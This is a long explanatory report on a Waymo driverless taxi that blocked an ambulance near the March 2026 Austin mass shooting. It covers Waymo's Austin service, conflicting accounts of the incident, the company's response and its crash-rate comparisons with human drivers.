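# The Waymo robotaxi that blocked an ambulance in Austin in March 2026

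## Waymo's driverless taxis in Austin before March 2026

On 1 March 2026 a driverless Waymo taxi stopped across a street in downtown Austin, Texas, and blocked an ambulance on its way to a mass shooting. A police officer got in and drove the car into a nearby parking garage.

Waymo is an American company that runs robotaxis, which are taxis with no human driver inside. They are a kind of autonomous vehicle (AV), a vehicle whose software does all the driving within set areas and conditions. Alphabet, the parent company of Google, is Waymo's majority investor and reports its results inside a division called Other Bets. *Waymo's backers valued it at $126 billion* (Hong, 2026) puts that division's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 at $372 million, about 0.29% of Alphabet's sales, and its operating loss at $2.05 billion. Other Bets also holds several unrelated businesses, so not all of that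 loss is Waymo's. Still, ride income plainly does not pay for the company's growth. Alphabet and outside investors put in $16 billion in February 2026, and in October Waymo took out its first loan, for $5 billion.

### How the cars drive

Waymo calls its sensors and driving software the "Waymo Driver" and installs them in other manufacturers' cars. For Austin it chose the Jaguar I-Pace, an electric car.

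Waymo's taxis sense their surroundings mainly with cameras, radar and lidar. Cameras pick up color, signs and traffic lights. Radar uses radio waves to measure the distance and speed of objects, and works in rain and fog. Lidar sends out laser pulses and times their return to build a three-dimensional picture by day or night. The industry has long disputed whether a driverless car needs all three, and Tesla, which also runs robotaxis in Austin, relies on cameras. In Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), Srikanth Thirumalai called cameras "incredible" but not enough.

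The cars also rely on a map. Before Waymo opens an area to riders, its staff drive the streets and record lanes, curbs, crossings and signals in far more detail than a phone's navigation app holds. On the road, the software compares the sensor readings with this map to locate the car to within a few centimeters. The map covers only fixed features, so the car has to use its sensors to detect everything else, including other cars, pedestrians, traffic cones and a fire engine parked across two lanes.

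The software then plans a path. It classifies the objects around the car, predicts where each is likely to move over the next few seconds, and compares possible routes for safety, legality and progress toward the destination. It repeats this many times a second to account for changes on the street. If no available path scores as safe enough, the car slows down or stops. This is a sensible default on most streets because a stationary car rarely hurts anyone, but a stopped car can also block an ambulance.

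For some of these situations Waymo has remote assistance. When a car's software cannot resolve a scene, such as a construction zone with an unclear way through, it sends a request to staff elsewhere, and one of them looks at the scene and sends back guidance. The software keeps driving the car, and the staff member does not steer, brake or accelerate. Waymo described this arrangement in a blog post and in a letter to Senator Edward Markey of Massachusetts, according to Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators*, which also gave the company's figure of roughly 70 agents on duty at a time. Remote assistance therefore gives nobody a way to drive a stuck car out of the road from a distance, but the car may act on an agent's guidance even when it is wrong. The Texas Tribune reported that in January 2026 an agent wrongly told a Waymo in Austin that it could pass a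 school bus, and the car illegally did so.

Waymo's Jaguars still have a steering wheel and pedals, so a police officer, firefighter or Waymo employee can switch off the automated driving and drive from the driver's seat. This is called a manual takeover, and Waymo publishes a guide to it for police, firefighters and ambulance crews.

### From 50,000 rides a week to half a million

Waymo was growing fast when the Austin incident happened. In May 2024 it gave about 50,000 paid rides a week, according to TechCrunch reporting cited by Oh in *Waymo's now serving more than 500,000 paid robotaxi rides every week*. By April 2025 it was giving more than 250,000 a week. Waymo (2025) reported over 14 million trips in 2025, more than three times the 2024 total, and said the company was on course for a million rides a week by the end of 2026.

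*Accelerating our global growth* (2026), Waymo's early February announcement of the $16 billion investment, gave the last official ride count before the incident, more than 400,000 a week across six metropolitan areas. Waymo also claimed a far lower rate of serious-injury crashes than human drivers have and described plans for more than 20 additional cities, including Tokyo and London.

In late February, the week before the shooting, Waymo began carrying passengers in four of the new cities: Dallas, Houston, San Antonio and Orlando. TechCentral.ie (2026) listed the six places it already served as Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Miami, Atlanta and Austin. That brought the total to ten, though in the four new cities Waymo at first took only riders it had invited through its app.

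The February figure of 400,000 paid rides a week is a better guide to the size of Waymo's service on the night of the shooting than the more commonly cited 500,000, though the true number had probably risen a little by that night. Waymo announced the 500,000 figure, which covers ten US cities, in a post on X on 26 March 2026, 25 days after the car blocked the ambulance. InsideEVs' *Waymo Has Doubled Its Weekly Ridership In Under A Year* reported it the same day.

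Waymo used about 3,000 cars for this work. Digital Today reported a fleet of 3,067 alongside the March milestone. Shortly after the shooting, Axios quoted Waymo's own figure of more than 3,000 vehicles in six cities. That count covers six cities rather than ten, so it probably predates the late-February launches, and the fleet in March may have been somewhat larger.

Waymo's fleet has grown since. In November 2026 the company filed software recalls covering 4,488 vehicles. In a software recall, a company formally notifies the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator of vehicle safety, of a safety defect and fixes it with a software update. The cars stay in service, and a recall of the whole fleet also gives a public count of its vehicles. FutureSearch, a forecasting service, compared the 4,488 with 3,871 vehicles in June, a rise of about 16%. By the end of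 October the service had reached 15 US cities.

The number of rides is harder to establish. Alphabet gave no weekly figure on its earnings calls in July and October, and on 17 November a Waymo spokesperson said only "over half a million trips each week", much the same as in March. Outside estimates differ widely. In *4 Million Trips Per Month?*, Herger (2026) estimated four million rides a month by taking 1.4 million monthly rides in the San Francisco Bay Area and scaling up by fleet size. That is over 900,000 a week.

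That looks too high. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) used data from the state's utilities regulator to count 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September, Waymo's busiest month there. If the Bay Area alone accounted for 1.4 million, only about 130,000 would be left for the rest of the state, including Los Angeles, where Waymo runs more than 900 cars. California's September rides come to about 357,000 a week from some 2,100 cars. If the rest of Waymo's fleet were equally busy, the national figure that month would have been near 650,000 a week, but cars in newer cities are probably less busy. FutureSearch's estimate of 550,000 to 700,000 seems about right. Unless Herger's figure is correct, Waymo is far from the million rides a week it was aiming for by the end of 2026.

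Hubbard also found that nearly half the miles Waymo now drives in California carry no passenger. Cars travel empty between riders, as the car that blocked the ambulance in Austin was doing.

In mid-November 2026, after California regulators barred Waymo from the state's freeways, the company suspended freeway driving nationwide. Its fleet went back to running mainly on local roads and minor state highways, according to Hogan in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*. The suspension did not cover downtown streets such as those around West Sixth Street in Austin.

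### The Austin service

Companies have tested self-driving cars in Austin since the mid-2010s. Texas law has barred cities from regulating these vehicles since 2017, so Austin's officials can advise the companies but cannot impose rules on them.

Tekedra Mawakana, one of Waymo's two chief executives, said in March 2024 that test rides for its current Austin service had started. By August, Google and Waymo employees were taking rides and members of the public were joining a waiting list, Fortune (2024) reported. In September, Waymo and the ride-hailing company Uber announced that they would offer the cars together in Austin and Atlanta. No robotaxi company had yet succeeded in Austin, according to Axios' *Waymo and Uber will bring robotaxis to Austin and Atlanta* (2024). The service opened to the public on 4 March 2025, as Fortune (2025) reported, almost exactly a year before the shooting.

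Riders in Austin book through the Uber app, rather than through Waymo's own app as in San Francisco and Los Angeles. They request an ordinary category of ride, such as UberX or Uber Comfort, and Uber may send a Waymo or a car with a human driver. Mawakana has called this "a little bit of a crapshoot". Uber's app matches the rider with the car, and Waymo's software drives it. Waymo gained access to Uber's large customer base from the first day, which was the reason for the arrangement, but it had no direct relationship with its passengers.

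Waymo has given notice that it will end Uber's exclusive hold on its cars in Austin, although reports in July and November 2026 described the partnership itself as ending. The notice also frees Uber to offer other companies' robotaxis there. *Waymo to end Uber exclusivity in Austin and Atlanta* (Popa, 2026) reported that Uber confirmed on Friday 24 July that Waymo plans to launch its own app in both cities in January 2028. It also noted that the two companies had parted ways in Phoenix the month before, and that Uber had made a string of complaints about safety and reliability. Waymo's present fleet stays on Uber until at least May 2028, when the contract runs out, according to TTNews' *Waymo explores options to leave Uber robotaxi deal*. The relationship may not last beyond then, as the Financial Times reported that Waymo was looking for a way out of the deal altogether. In early November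 2026, Uber was still the only app through which anyone in Austin could book a Waymo, according to EconoTimes' *Waymo Plans Direct App Bookings in Austin, Atlanta Starting January 2028*.

Waymo does not publish exact fleet sizes by city, so the number of its cars in Austin on 1 March 2026 can only be estimated. Fortune (2025) reported about 100 less than four months after the launch. By September 2026 Waymo had more than 300 cars there and a service area of 150 square miles, according to a Bloomberg table that cited Waymo and was reproduced by Herger. Austin then had Waymo's fourth-largest fleet, behind San Francisco, Los Angeles and Phoenix. The fleet in March 2026 was most likely between those two sizes, and the service area was probably no larger than in September.

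Tesla also started a service in Austin in June 2025, with about a dozen cars under human supervision, and by early 2026 Volkswagen and Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, were testing there. But Waymo had been carrying paying passengers in the city without a driver for a year, at all hours and in the busiest parts of downtown. Early on Sunday 1 March, one of its cars was on its way to pick up a rider near West Sixth Street, a popular bar district, a company official confirmed to Axios (*Waymo robotaxi blocks EMS responding to Austin mass shooting*).

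## What happened near West Sixth Street on 1 March 2026

The shooting started at about 1:58 a.m., as Buford's, a bar at West Sixth and Rio Grande streets, was preparing to close. A man driving a black Cadillac SUV south on Rio Grande pulled up beside the bar and fired a pistol into the crowd outside, according to Austin Police's *APD Investigates the March 1, 2026, Officer-Involved Shooting* (2026). He then drove west on Sixth, parked near Wood Street, got out with a rifle, shot a pedestrian and headed back toward the bar. Most of his victims were outside Buford's or on the sidewalks nearby, according to Click2Houston's *Austin authorities to hold press conference on West Sixth Street shooting* (2026).

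Police reached the scene within 57 seconds, as did medics from Austin-Travis County Emergency Medical Services (ATCEMS), which runs the ambulances. Police, fire and ambulance units routinely wait in the Sixth Street district on weekend nights because of the crowds, EMS1 reported. Police Chief Lisa Davis said the first units were 55 or 56 seconds away, to the east, when the call went out. At 2:03 three officers found the gunman near Sixth and West Avenue. He fired at them, they shot him, and he died at the scene.

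The shooting was over in about five minutes. Treating the wounded and getting them to hospital took much longer, and meanwhile Waymo's cars held up ambulances in two places. A bystander filmed the first obstruction, and the video spread widely. The public knows about the second from testimony on 29 April at a joint meeting of the city council's Public Safety and Mobility committees, to which Waymo sent nobody. The agenda, City of Austin's *April 29, 2026 Public Safety Committee Special Called Meeting* (2026), lists a briefing on autonomous vehicles by Commander Roger Patterson of ATCEMS, Lieutenant William White of the police and Battalion Chief Matthew Holmes of the fire department. The heads of their departments were to brief the members separately on the shooting.

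### The car on Nueces Street

Patterson told the committees that a Waymo stopped in the middle of Nueces Street and blocked an ambulance "approximately eight minutes later". The Austin Chronicle quoted this just after giving the time of the first 911 call, 1:58, so the car probably blocked the ambulance at about 2:06, three minutes after police shot the gunman. It stopped about a block and a half from Buford's, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Austin first responders raise concerns about self-driving vehicles*.

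Waymo said a rider hailed the car after the shooting, FOX 7 Austin's *Austin 6th Street shooting* reported. If that and Patterson's timing are both right, the rider requested the car and it drove to Nueces Street within about eight minutes of the first shots. According to Waymo, the car detected that the road ahead was blocked and was partway through a U-turn when an ambulance appeared.

Matthew Turnage posted the video of what happened next on TikTok. Particle.news' *Video Shows Waymo Robotaxi Briefly Blocking Ambulance During Austin Mass Shooting Response* reported that Turnage had ordered the car through Uber. A news digest is weak evidence for this, and Waymo referred only to "a rider".

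The nearly two-minute video shows the Waymo sideways across the street and an ambulance behind it with its lights flashing. A woman pleads with the car to go, and a man answers that they probably need to get into it, Axios reported. The car edges forward without opening a gap. According to Futurism's *Immovable Object*, it "fidgets in place" until the ambulance driver reverses out and takes a different route.

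A police officer arrives about 30 seconds into the video. According to Axios, which gives the most detailed account, he used a cellphone to scan a QR code on the side of the car, which connected him to Waymo staff. After about 30 seconds, he opened the car and climbed into the front seat. Still in contact with Waymo, he then took nearly a minute to switch off the automated driving and drive the car into a nearby parking garage.

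The officer told the Waymo operator that the car had to move because of an active shooter (Natario, 2026, *Video shows Waymo robo-taxi stopped in the road blocking first responders*). According to the timings above, the gunman was already down, but an officer a block and a half away may not have known that, or whether there was a second attacker.

### The cars at Sixth and Guadalupe

Minutes later, the fire department had set up a corridor for ambulances between Sixth and Seventh streets. Firefighters then reported four or five Waymos lined up at Sixth and Guadalupe, about three blocks east of Buford's, with ambulances queuing behind them.

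Holmes told the committees that firefighters and police officers used hand signals to direct the cars to continue south. They tried for several minutes, through several cycles of the traffic light, but the cars did not respond. White said Austin police had seen the same problem with officers' signals since July 2023. The Chronicle reported that the cars eventually moved after responders contacted Waymo's remote assistance. It did not report whether the cars drove themselves with guidance from Waymo's staff or someone on the street took the wheel.

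This second obstruction looks more serious than the first. It involved several cars and more than one ambulance, and it probably lasted longer. Downtown traffic lights commonly take one to two minutes per cycle, so "several" cycles probably took at least three minutes, not counting the time responders spent reaching Waymo.

The evidence for it is thinner and rests mainly on Holmes' testimony and on what firefighters reported to their department. Press accounts of the meeting don't give a clock time, the number of ambulances, or whether the ambulances were heading to the scene or leaving it with patients. Still, Holmes was speaking in public for a department whose crews were there, and Waymo did not dispute the account or mention these cars in the statements that FOX 7 Austin and the Chronicle printed.

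Most coverage did not mention the Guadalupe cars. Texas Public Radio's *Austin first responders highlight concerns with self-driving vehicles during emergencies* (2026) covered the same meeting but described only the car in the bystander video. FOX 7 Austin's reporter described at least two videos from that night, one of the car blocking the ambulance and one of another Waymo "frozen because of all the foot traffic in the area". The report does not give the second car's location, so that car could be one of those at Guadalupe or a further stuck car.

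### The avoidance zone

Austin has a procedure meant to keep robotaxis away from scenes like this one. When officials expect an incident to draw many first responders, they email an alert to the autonomous vehicle companies in the city, asking each to set up an avoidance zone, or geofence, which is an area the company tells its cars not to enter. The city asks for a radius of 1,000 feet for at least an hour.

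Patterson said Waymo's zone on 1 March was "significantly smaller than the 1,000-foot radius that we were expecting". He gave no figure for its actual size in the remarks the Chronicle quoted. The Chronicle also reported that the zone did not go up quickly.

Accounts differ on how long the companies took to set up the avoidance zone. Council Member Paige Ellis, who chairs the Mobility Committee, told FOX 7 Austin in March that the AV companies put the zone in place about half an hour after dispatchers told them to stay clear. Waymo told the station that it placed "initial avoidance zones" as soon as the city told it of an incident, and expanded them as the city clarified how big the incident was.

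Both accounts could be true. Ellis may have been counting to when the zone reached full size, and Waymo to when it drew the first, smaller one. But Ellis was passing on what council members had "since learned", and Waymo gave no times. The time stamps on the city's email and on each change to Waymo's map would settle the matter, but neither side gave them to FOX 7. Ellis also overstated the gap by describing it as half an hour "with an active shooter situation going on", since police shot the gunman five minutes after the first call. But the cars held up ambulances, which were coming and going for much longer than that.

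A full-size zone, drawn promptly, would probably have prevented the obstruction on Nueces Street. Blocks in downtown Austin are roughly 350 feet long, so a pickup a block and a half from Buford's was well inside a 1,000-foot circle around the bar. Waymo would have had to refuse the trip or move the pickup point. The effect at Sixth and Guadalupe is less clear because that intersection is three blocks from the bar, a little over 1,000 feet, at the very edge of the circle. A zone centered slightly farther west would have missed it. Even then, a prompt zone might have reduced traffic there by stopping trips bound for the blocks around the bar.

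### Where the reports conflict

News outlets have published different versions of several basic facts about the night. Most of the differences have simple explanations.

Austin Police said the first call to police came at 1:58 a.m., and the Chronicle gave the same time in its report of the April meeting. Texas Public Radio (2026) reported that ATCEMS received its call at 1:59, which fits the police time if medics were told shortly after police. KUT News' *Austin Signal*, introducing a press conference the day after the shooting, also put the first call just before 2 a.m. FOX 7 Austin's first report on the Waymo video gave an earlier time of around 1:40 a.m.

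The 1:40 figure is almost certainly wrong. Officers arrived within a minute of the first call and shot the gunman at 2:03, so a call at 1:40 would mean he remained at large for more than 20 minutes after police arrived. Counting Patterson's eight minutes from 1:40 would also mean the Waymo blocked the ambulance at 1:48, ten minutes before the time police give for the gunman's attack.

Published figures for the length of the blockage on Nueces Street range from about a minute, in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), to "several minutes", in Futurism, but they mostly measure different things.

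| Source | Length given | What it appears to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Axios, in April | About a minute | The time the ambulance spent trying to pass |
| Natario | More than a minute | The time the car blocked the road |
| The Texas Tribune | A minute and a half to two minutes | From the officer's arrival to a clear road |
| FOX 7 Austin | About two minutes | The time the officer took to move the car |
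| Waymo, quoted by Axios | Under three minutes | The whole episode |
| Austin police, quoted by Texas Public Radio | "A few minutes" | The time the officer took to move the car |
| Futurism | "Several minutes" | The car's hesitation |

The video is the best evidence. It runs for nearly two minutes, and the car is across the road for most of that time. By the end, the officer has driven it into the garage. Nobody knows exactly how long the car had been there before filming started. Waymo has logs of the car's movements, though it also has an interest in a low number. Its figure of under three minutes allows up to about a minute before the video begins, so the car most likely obstructed the street for two to three minutes. The officer appears half a minute into the video, which is hard to reconcile with the car hesitating for several minutes before the police stepped in.

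The ambulance probably waited for less time than the street was blocked. Its driver appears to have backed out before the officer got behind the wheel, which happened about a minute into the video. About a minute is therefore a reasonable estimate for the ambulance's wait, but too low for the blockage. Neither figure includes the time the detour added.

It is well established that the ambulance rerouted. Patterson told the committees that it did, and Natario, Futurism and the Texas Tribune all describe it turning back or looking for another way. Captain Christa Stedman, a spokesperson for ATCEMS, told Axios on the day that the officer moved the car quickly "so ATCEMS units could proceed", which reads as if the ambulance waited and then drove through. She may have meant other units, which could have used Nueces Street once it was clear.

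Axios first reported that the officer talked to Waymo through the car's speaker system, after which the car "drives away" into the garage. Three days later, it reported that he had scanned a QR code and taken manual control of the car, and Axios' *Austin shooting puts spotlight on Waymo* repeated that version. The later account is better supported because it follows the video step by step and matches the procedure in Waymo's guide for first responders, and because Austin police told the committees that the officer drove the car himself. He may still have used the speaker, since he could have contacted Waymo by scanning the code and then talked to them through the car.

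Early reports counted three dead, including the gunman, and 14 in hospital. One of the wounded, Jorge Pederson, died in hospital on the afternoon of 2 March, and by 5 March police had learned of more victims. They revised the total to 19 people killed or injured, including the gunman. Four had died and 15 had survived. The Chronicle gave the same figures after the April meeting. The Texas Tribune and Community Impact's *Central Austin Edition* (2026) did too, except that they left the gunman out of the dead. Their three dead are therefore not the same three people as in the early reports.

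ATCEMS confirmed that the Waymo interfered with one of its ambulances, and FOX 7 Austin's March reports also refer to an ambulance. The station's April report, *Waymo declines to meet with Austin leaders to discuss interactions*, mistakenly described the vehicle in the video as a fire truck.

### Whether the delay affected patients

Robert Luckritz, the chief of ATCEMS, addressed the video at a press conference on Monday 2 March. "We don't believe it had any impact on patient outcomes," he said. Stedman was slightly more cautious the day before, telling Axios that responders resolved the problem "without a significant impact to patient care". City officials took the same position at the April meeting.

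Luckritz gave two reasons, and the better known one is weak. He pointed out that crews were on the scene within 57 seconds, but those were the first units, which arrived at about 1:59. The blocked ambulance met the Waymo some seven minutes later, at about 2:06. Medics were already treating people by then, which makes serious harm from a short delay less likely, but the 57-second figure doesn't show how late the blocked ambulance was or whether a patient was waiting for it.

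His other reason is stronger. ATCEMS had more than 20 units responding, so the treatment of the wounded did not depend on one ambulance. Luckritz's early count was 17 patients, of whom three died at the scene and 14 went to hospital. Some of the units may not have been ambulances, but there were probably more than enough. The blocked ambulance was also close to the bar and had another route.

The speed of the evacuation also supports the finding. Luckritz said the critically injured had all left the scene within 24 minutes, and everyone else within 47, which is fast for so many gunshot victims. If he was counting from the first call, the last critical patient left at about 2:22, so the car on Nueces Street, and quite possibly the cars at Guadalupe, held up ambulances while crews were still moving the most badly hurt. The 24-minute total cannot show whether a particular patient would have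 left sooner on a clear road.

Luckritz also gave his judgment about outcomes before all of them were known. Two of the wounded were still in critical condition, and doctors were expected to take a third off life support. ATCEMS did not release figures with his judgment that would let anyone else check it. No official has linked any death to either obstruction.

It would help to know when dispatchers sent the blocked ambulance, when it reached the scene, and whether it then carried a patient. In his notice of the April meeting, *April 29 Special Called Joint Committee Meeting on Autonomous Vehicles*, Qadri (2026) told council members that staff would present after-action reviews from the public safety departments. Press reports of the meeting quote no such times. Waymo gave officials what it called a "detailed and confidential overview" of the event. On 5 March the police released material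 including 911 recordings, radio traffic and body-camera video, but it concerned the gunman and the officers who shot him. Their list of the material includes no footage from the officer who moved the Waymo.

The official finding is probably right about Nueces Street. The ambulance lost perhaps a minute or two plus the time for its detour, medics were already with the victims, and other crews were available. The finding does not extend to Sixth and Guadalupe. The Chronicle applies it to "the initial blockage on Nueces", and Luckritz was answering questions about the video when he spoke in March. Several ambulances waited behind the cars at Guadalupe for several minutes. If any were carrying patients, that delay could have mattered more than the one in the video. ATCEMS' dispatch records should show whether any were.

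## Waymo's response and the case in its favour

By the day after the shooting, Waymo had given FOX 7 Austin its account of what happened on Nueces Street. It said the car was nearing its pickup point when it "identified a road blockage and began executing a U-turn." An ambulance appeared partway through the turn, and the car "briefly yielded and was assisted by a nearby officer." The company said it was "dedicated to learning from this situation."

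Nothing in the timeline contradicts this account, and the video supports part of it, since a half-finished U-turn would leave a car sideways across the street. But Waymo's wording understates what happened. "Yield" means to give way, and the car blocked the ambulance. Its software may have stopped because stopping for an ambulance is usually right, but a car that stops in the middle of a U-turn obstructs the street. "Assisted" is an even greater understatement, since the officer had to drive the car away himself.

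Waymo also did not say that the ambulance backed out and took another route, or whether remote assistance had advised the car before the officer arrived. It did not mention its avoidance zone, which ATCEMS said was too small, or the cars at Sixth and Guadalupe. FOX 7 was asking about the video, so a statement about one car was a fair answer. Still, responders had called Waymo's remote assistance about the Guadalupe cars, so the company had reason to know about them that night.

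In a later version of Waymo's explanation, reported by CBS News, the car was turning around to clear the way. This is slightly more favourable to the car than the first account, in which it turned because the road ahead was blocked and the ambulance arrived afterward. The difference may come only from a reporter's paraphrase. The first account is better evidence because FOX 7 quoted Waymo directly.

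Waymo said little else about the event that week. In a statement to the Texas Tribune, it thanked first responders and promised "continuous learning", but did not describe what the cars had done. Axios reported Waymo's figures that roughly 70 remote assistance agents are on duty at a time, half in Arizona or Michigan and half in the Philippines. With more than 3,000 cars in the fleet, that is about one agent for every 43 cars. Most cars need no help at any given moment, but an emergency downtown can leave several stuck at once.

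### Private briefings instead of a public meeting

Five council members invited Waymo to the joint committee meeting of 29 April, but the company declined. "We've already had the substantive conversations this moment calls for," a spokesperson told Axios, saying Waymo had spoken with all five members' offices, more than 15 city officials and "the highest levels of state government". The company said it had answered every question about the event and Waymo's emergency protocols, and had described what it had learned and the improvements it planned.

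Shweta Shrivastava, a senior director of product management at Waymo, gave a second reason. She said city officials already had a direct line to the company and that a forum like the one on 29 April was "probably not the most effective way to really get into the details."

She has a point about details, since a company can go through vehicle logs and camera footage in private that it would hesitate to show at a public hearing. But Waymo could have held the private briefings and also attended the hearing, and it would have had little left to prepare after briefing the five offices. Because its overview was confidential, Austin residents cannot compare it with what Patterson and the fire department's Matthew Holmes told the committees. The briefings also did not satisfy the people who received them. Council Member Zo Qadri said Waymo had made no verbal or written commitment to adopt the solutions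 that city staff had outlined, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo declines to meet with Austin leaders*.

Because of the refusal, Waymo also had nobody there to correct Holmes's public account of the Guadalupe obstruction or explain what had happened. When the Austin Chronicle asked why nobody had attended, Waymo repeated almost word for word what it had said before the meeting.

The day before the meeting, Axios' *What Waymo's future in Austin may look like* (2026) carried a longer interview with Shrivastava. She said of the new state rules for driverless cars, "We don't resist questions. We welcome those." Asked whether Waymo was changing how it dealt with the city's concerns, she said she "wouldn't say it's a change". She argued that officials sometimes hear about a bad incident through social media when they should look at "the aggregate safety performance", an argument that has been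 Waymo's main defense since.

According to the interview, Waymo had 300 cars in Austin by late April and had expanded its service area there from 40 to 130 square miles in a year. The fleet was therefore probably much closer to 300 cars than to 100 on the night of the shooting, eight weeks earlier.

### The "Avoid the Area" zone

Waymo announced one specific change. It told Axios in April that it had expanded its "Avoid the Area" zone for emergency alerts, which appears to be its name for the avoidance zone. It didn't give a radius, so nobody outside the company and its briefings can tell whether the new zone meets the 1,000 feet Austin asks for.

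The zone's size was also only part of the problem. If Council Member Paige Ellis is right that the zone took about half an hour to set up on 1 March, even a larger one would have come too late to keep the car off Nueces Street. After the April meeting, Austin officials still wanted faster geofencing, among other changes, so they evidently did not think the expansion had solved the problem.

Texas now requires robotaxi companies to have emergency response plans (EMS1, *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents*, 2026), although Waymo already had a guide for first responders. In July NHTSA told the industry to stop its cars from blocking first responders and wanted changes by the end of the month (NewsTalk 1230, *NHTSA Sends Warning To Robotaxi Companies*, 2026). One of Waymo's two software recalls in November concerned cars that failed to stay stopped for police hand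 signals (Rivers, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, 2026). The cars at Guadalupe had the opposite fault and did not move.

### A short delay and a working procedure

Much of the case for Waymo is that the blockage on Nueces Street was short and ATCEMS found no harm to patients, but neither point applies to the cars at Guadalupe.

The officer also had a way to move the car. Jay Blazek Crossley told the Texas Tribune that police already had a system for moving a stuck car themselves, one that "didn't exist four years ago." Crossley runs Farm & City, a nonprofit that campaigns for safer transportation, and has no evident stake in defending Waymo. Captain Christa Stedman of ATCEMS told Axios that the officer followed established protocol and that responders prepare for this kind of problem.

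Waymo deserves some credit for preparing first responders. It trains them, and in San Antonio it met with the police and fire departments late in 2025, months before its cars carried passengers there. But Dallas officials were still working out their protocols in the week after the shooting, when Waymo was already operating in the city. In June, *Waymo blocks Dallas road as first responders rush to explosion* (DeLatte, 2026) described body-camera video of a deputy constable driving an empty Waymo out of the way of emergency crews after a fatal gas explosion at an apartment building.

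In both cities, an officer successfully took over the car and moved it. But the procedure only helps after a car has failed. On Nueces Street, it cleared the road after the ambulance crew had given up on getting through, and it tied up a police officer a block and a half from a mass shooting. It also requires a spare officer for each car, which is harder to arrange when four or five are stuck at one intersection.

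Tray Gober, an Austin personal injury lawyer and a critic of Waymo, accepts much of the company's argument. He told the Tribune that self-driving vehicles will mean fewer crashes, but he does not think they are ready. Adie Tomer, who studies transportation at the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, was more favorable: "Their fatality rate is already much lower."

Tomer may well be right, but the evidence on deaths is far weaker than the evidence on injuries. Waymo does not publish a separate comparison for fatal crashes because it has not driven enough miles for a statistically significant result.

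### How often Waymo's cars crash

Waymo's newest comparison runs through June 2026. By then its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta, including 21.1 million in Austin. The company counts crashes from the reports NHTSA requires it to file, regardless of who was at fault.

Waymo's researchers calculate the human crash rate from police crash records and state estimates of miles driven in the same areas. They count only passenger vehicles and leave out freeways. They give more weight to the neighborhoods where Waymo drives most, since busy downtown streets have more crashes per mile than quiet suburbs. Many crashes are never reported to the police, so the researchers raise the human rate for injury crashes, assuming that 32% go unreported. They don't adjust the rates for serious injuries or airbag deployments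 in this way, which probably biases those two comparisons slightly against Waymo.

Multiplying the human rate by Waymo's miles gives the number of crashes that average human drivers would have had over the same distance.

| Outcome | Waymo crashes | Expected for human drivers | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
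| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79% to 85% |

The crash counts were calculated from Waymo's published differences and percentages. The intervals are approximate Poisson intervals, a standard method for rare events, based on Waymo's counts and treating the human rate as exact. They account for chance but not for faults in the comparison. All three intervals are far from zero, so luck cannot explain the gap.

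The figure Waymo advertises most, a 95% reduction in serious injuries, is based on three crashes. The crash count could rise, because Waymo classes a crash as "unknown" in this category until it obtains the police report. Three more serious crashes would lower the reduction to about 90%, which would still be very large.

People outside the cars benefit too. Waymo's cars had 93% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 86% fewer that injured cyclists. They also had 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, and 48% fewer front-to-rear crashes.

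The published rates imply that Waymo had 11 injury crashes in Austin and that human drivers would have had about 68. Waymo had no serious-injury crashes there, against an expected three or four. That is encouraging, but with so few expected, zero is only just beyond what chance might produce.

The overall result has also been steady as the service has grown. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), which compares the kinds of crash that driverless cars and people have, reports that an early Waymo study covering 7.1 million miles found 80% fewer injury crashes. In March 2026 Waymo reported a reduction of 82%, the same as in June. Its researchers had described the method in a journal article, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025).

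### Checks by outside researchers

Waymo's employees chose the benchmark and did the analysis, so an outside check matters. The best one comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research organization funded by American car insurers. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, handled unreported crashes differently. They read the reports on driverless cars and asked whether a reasonable person would have called the police about each incident, instead of adjusting the human figures upward.

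Researchers judged that 22% of 736 incidents from July 2021 to December 2024, involving several companies, were or might have been worth reporting. Of those, 64 involved Waymo cars driving without a human, over about 50 million miles. Waymo's rate was 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers in the same places and years, or 68% lower (95% interval: 60% to 75%). Its rate of crashes with injuries was 81% lower (68% to 89%).

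The injury result is almost identical to Waymo's own, although the method was different. The analysis was independent, but Waymo supplied the mileage and filed the crash reports. IIHS wants federal regulators to require standard mileage reports from every company. Its president, David Harkey, said in IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that the present system "isn't good enough" to monitor a large expansion continuously.

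The study covers too few miles to support much of a conclusion about deaths. Human drivers in the sample were in about 2.2 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, or about one per 50 million. Waymo had none in 50 million miles, but an average group of human drivers would also have had none over that distance about a third of the time.

Austin was the exception, with a Waymo crash rate 3% higher than the human rate. But that rate came from only two crashes in 2024, when the company had barely begun driving in the city without a human driver. The Texas Tribune compared 15,872 crashes in Travis County in 2024 with two that the city recorded involving self-driving cars, but the cars had driven too few miles for the comparison to be informative. At the rate IIHS found, two crashes imply roughly 560,000 miles of driving, over which human drivers would also have had about two. Waymo's later figures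 for Austin are much better evidence because they cover nearly 40 times as many miles.

Waymo also cites work on insurance claims with Swiss Re, a company that insures insurers. It found that over 25 million miles, Waymo's cars had 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer bodily injury claims than human drivers in general. Compared with people driving recent models, they had 86% and 90% fewer, so newer cars with better safety equipment do not explain the difference.

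All these comparisons use human averages that include drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers, so a lower rate does not show that Waymo drives as well as a careful person. They also include empty Waymo cars, which have nobody inside to hurt. Of Waymo's 64 crashes in the IIHS study, 31 involved a car with no one in it, and these were less likely to cause an injury. Empty cars cannot explain the whole gap, however, because airbags deploy whether or not anyone is aboard, and the reduction in crashes that deploy airbags is just as large.

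### Whether the crash record answers the complaint

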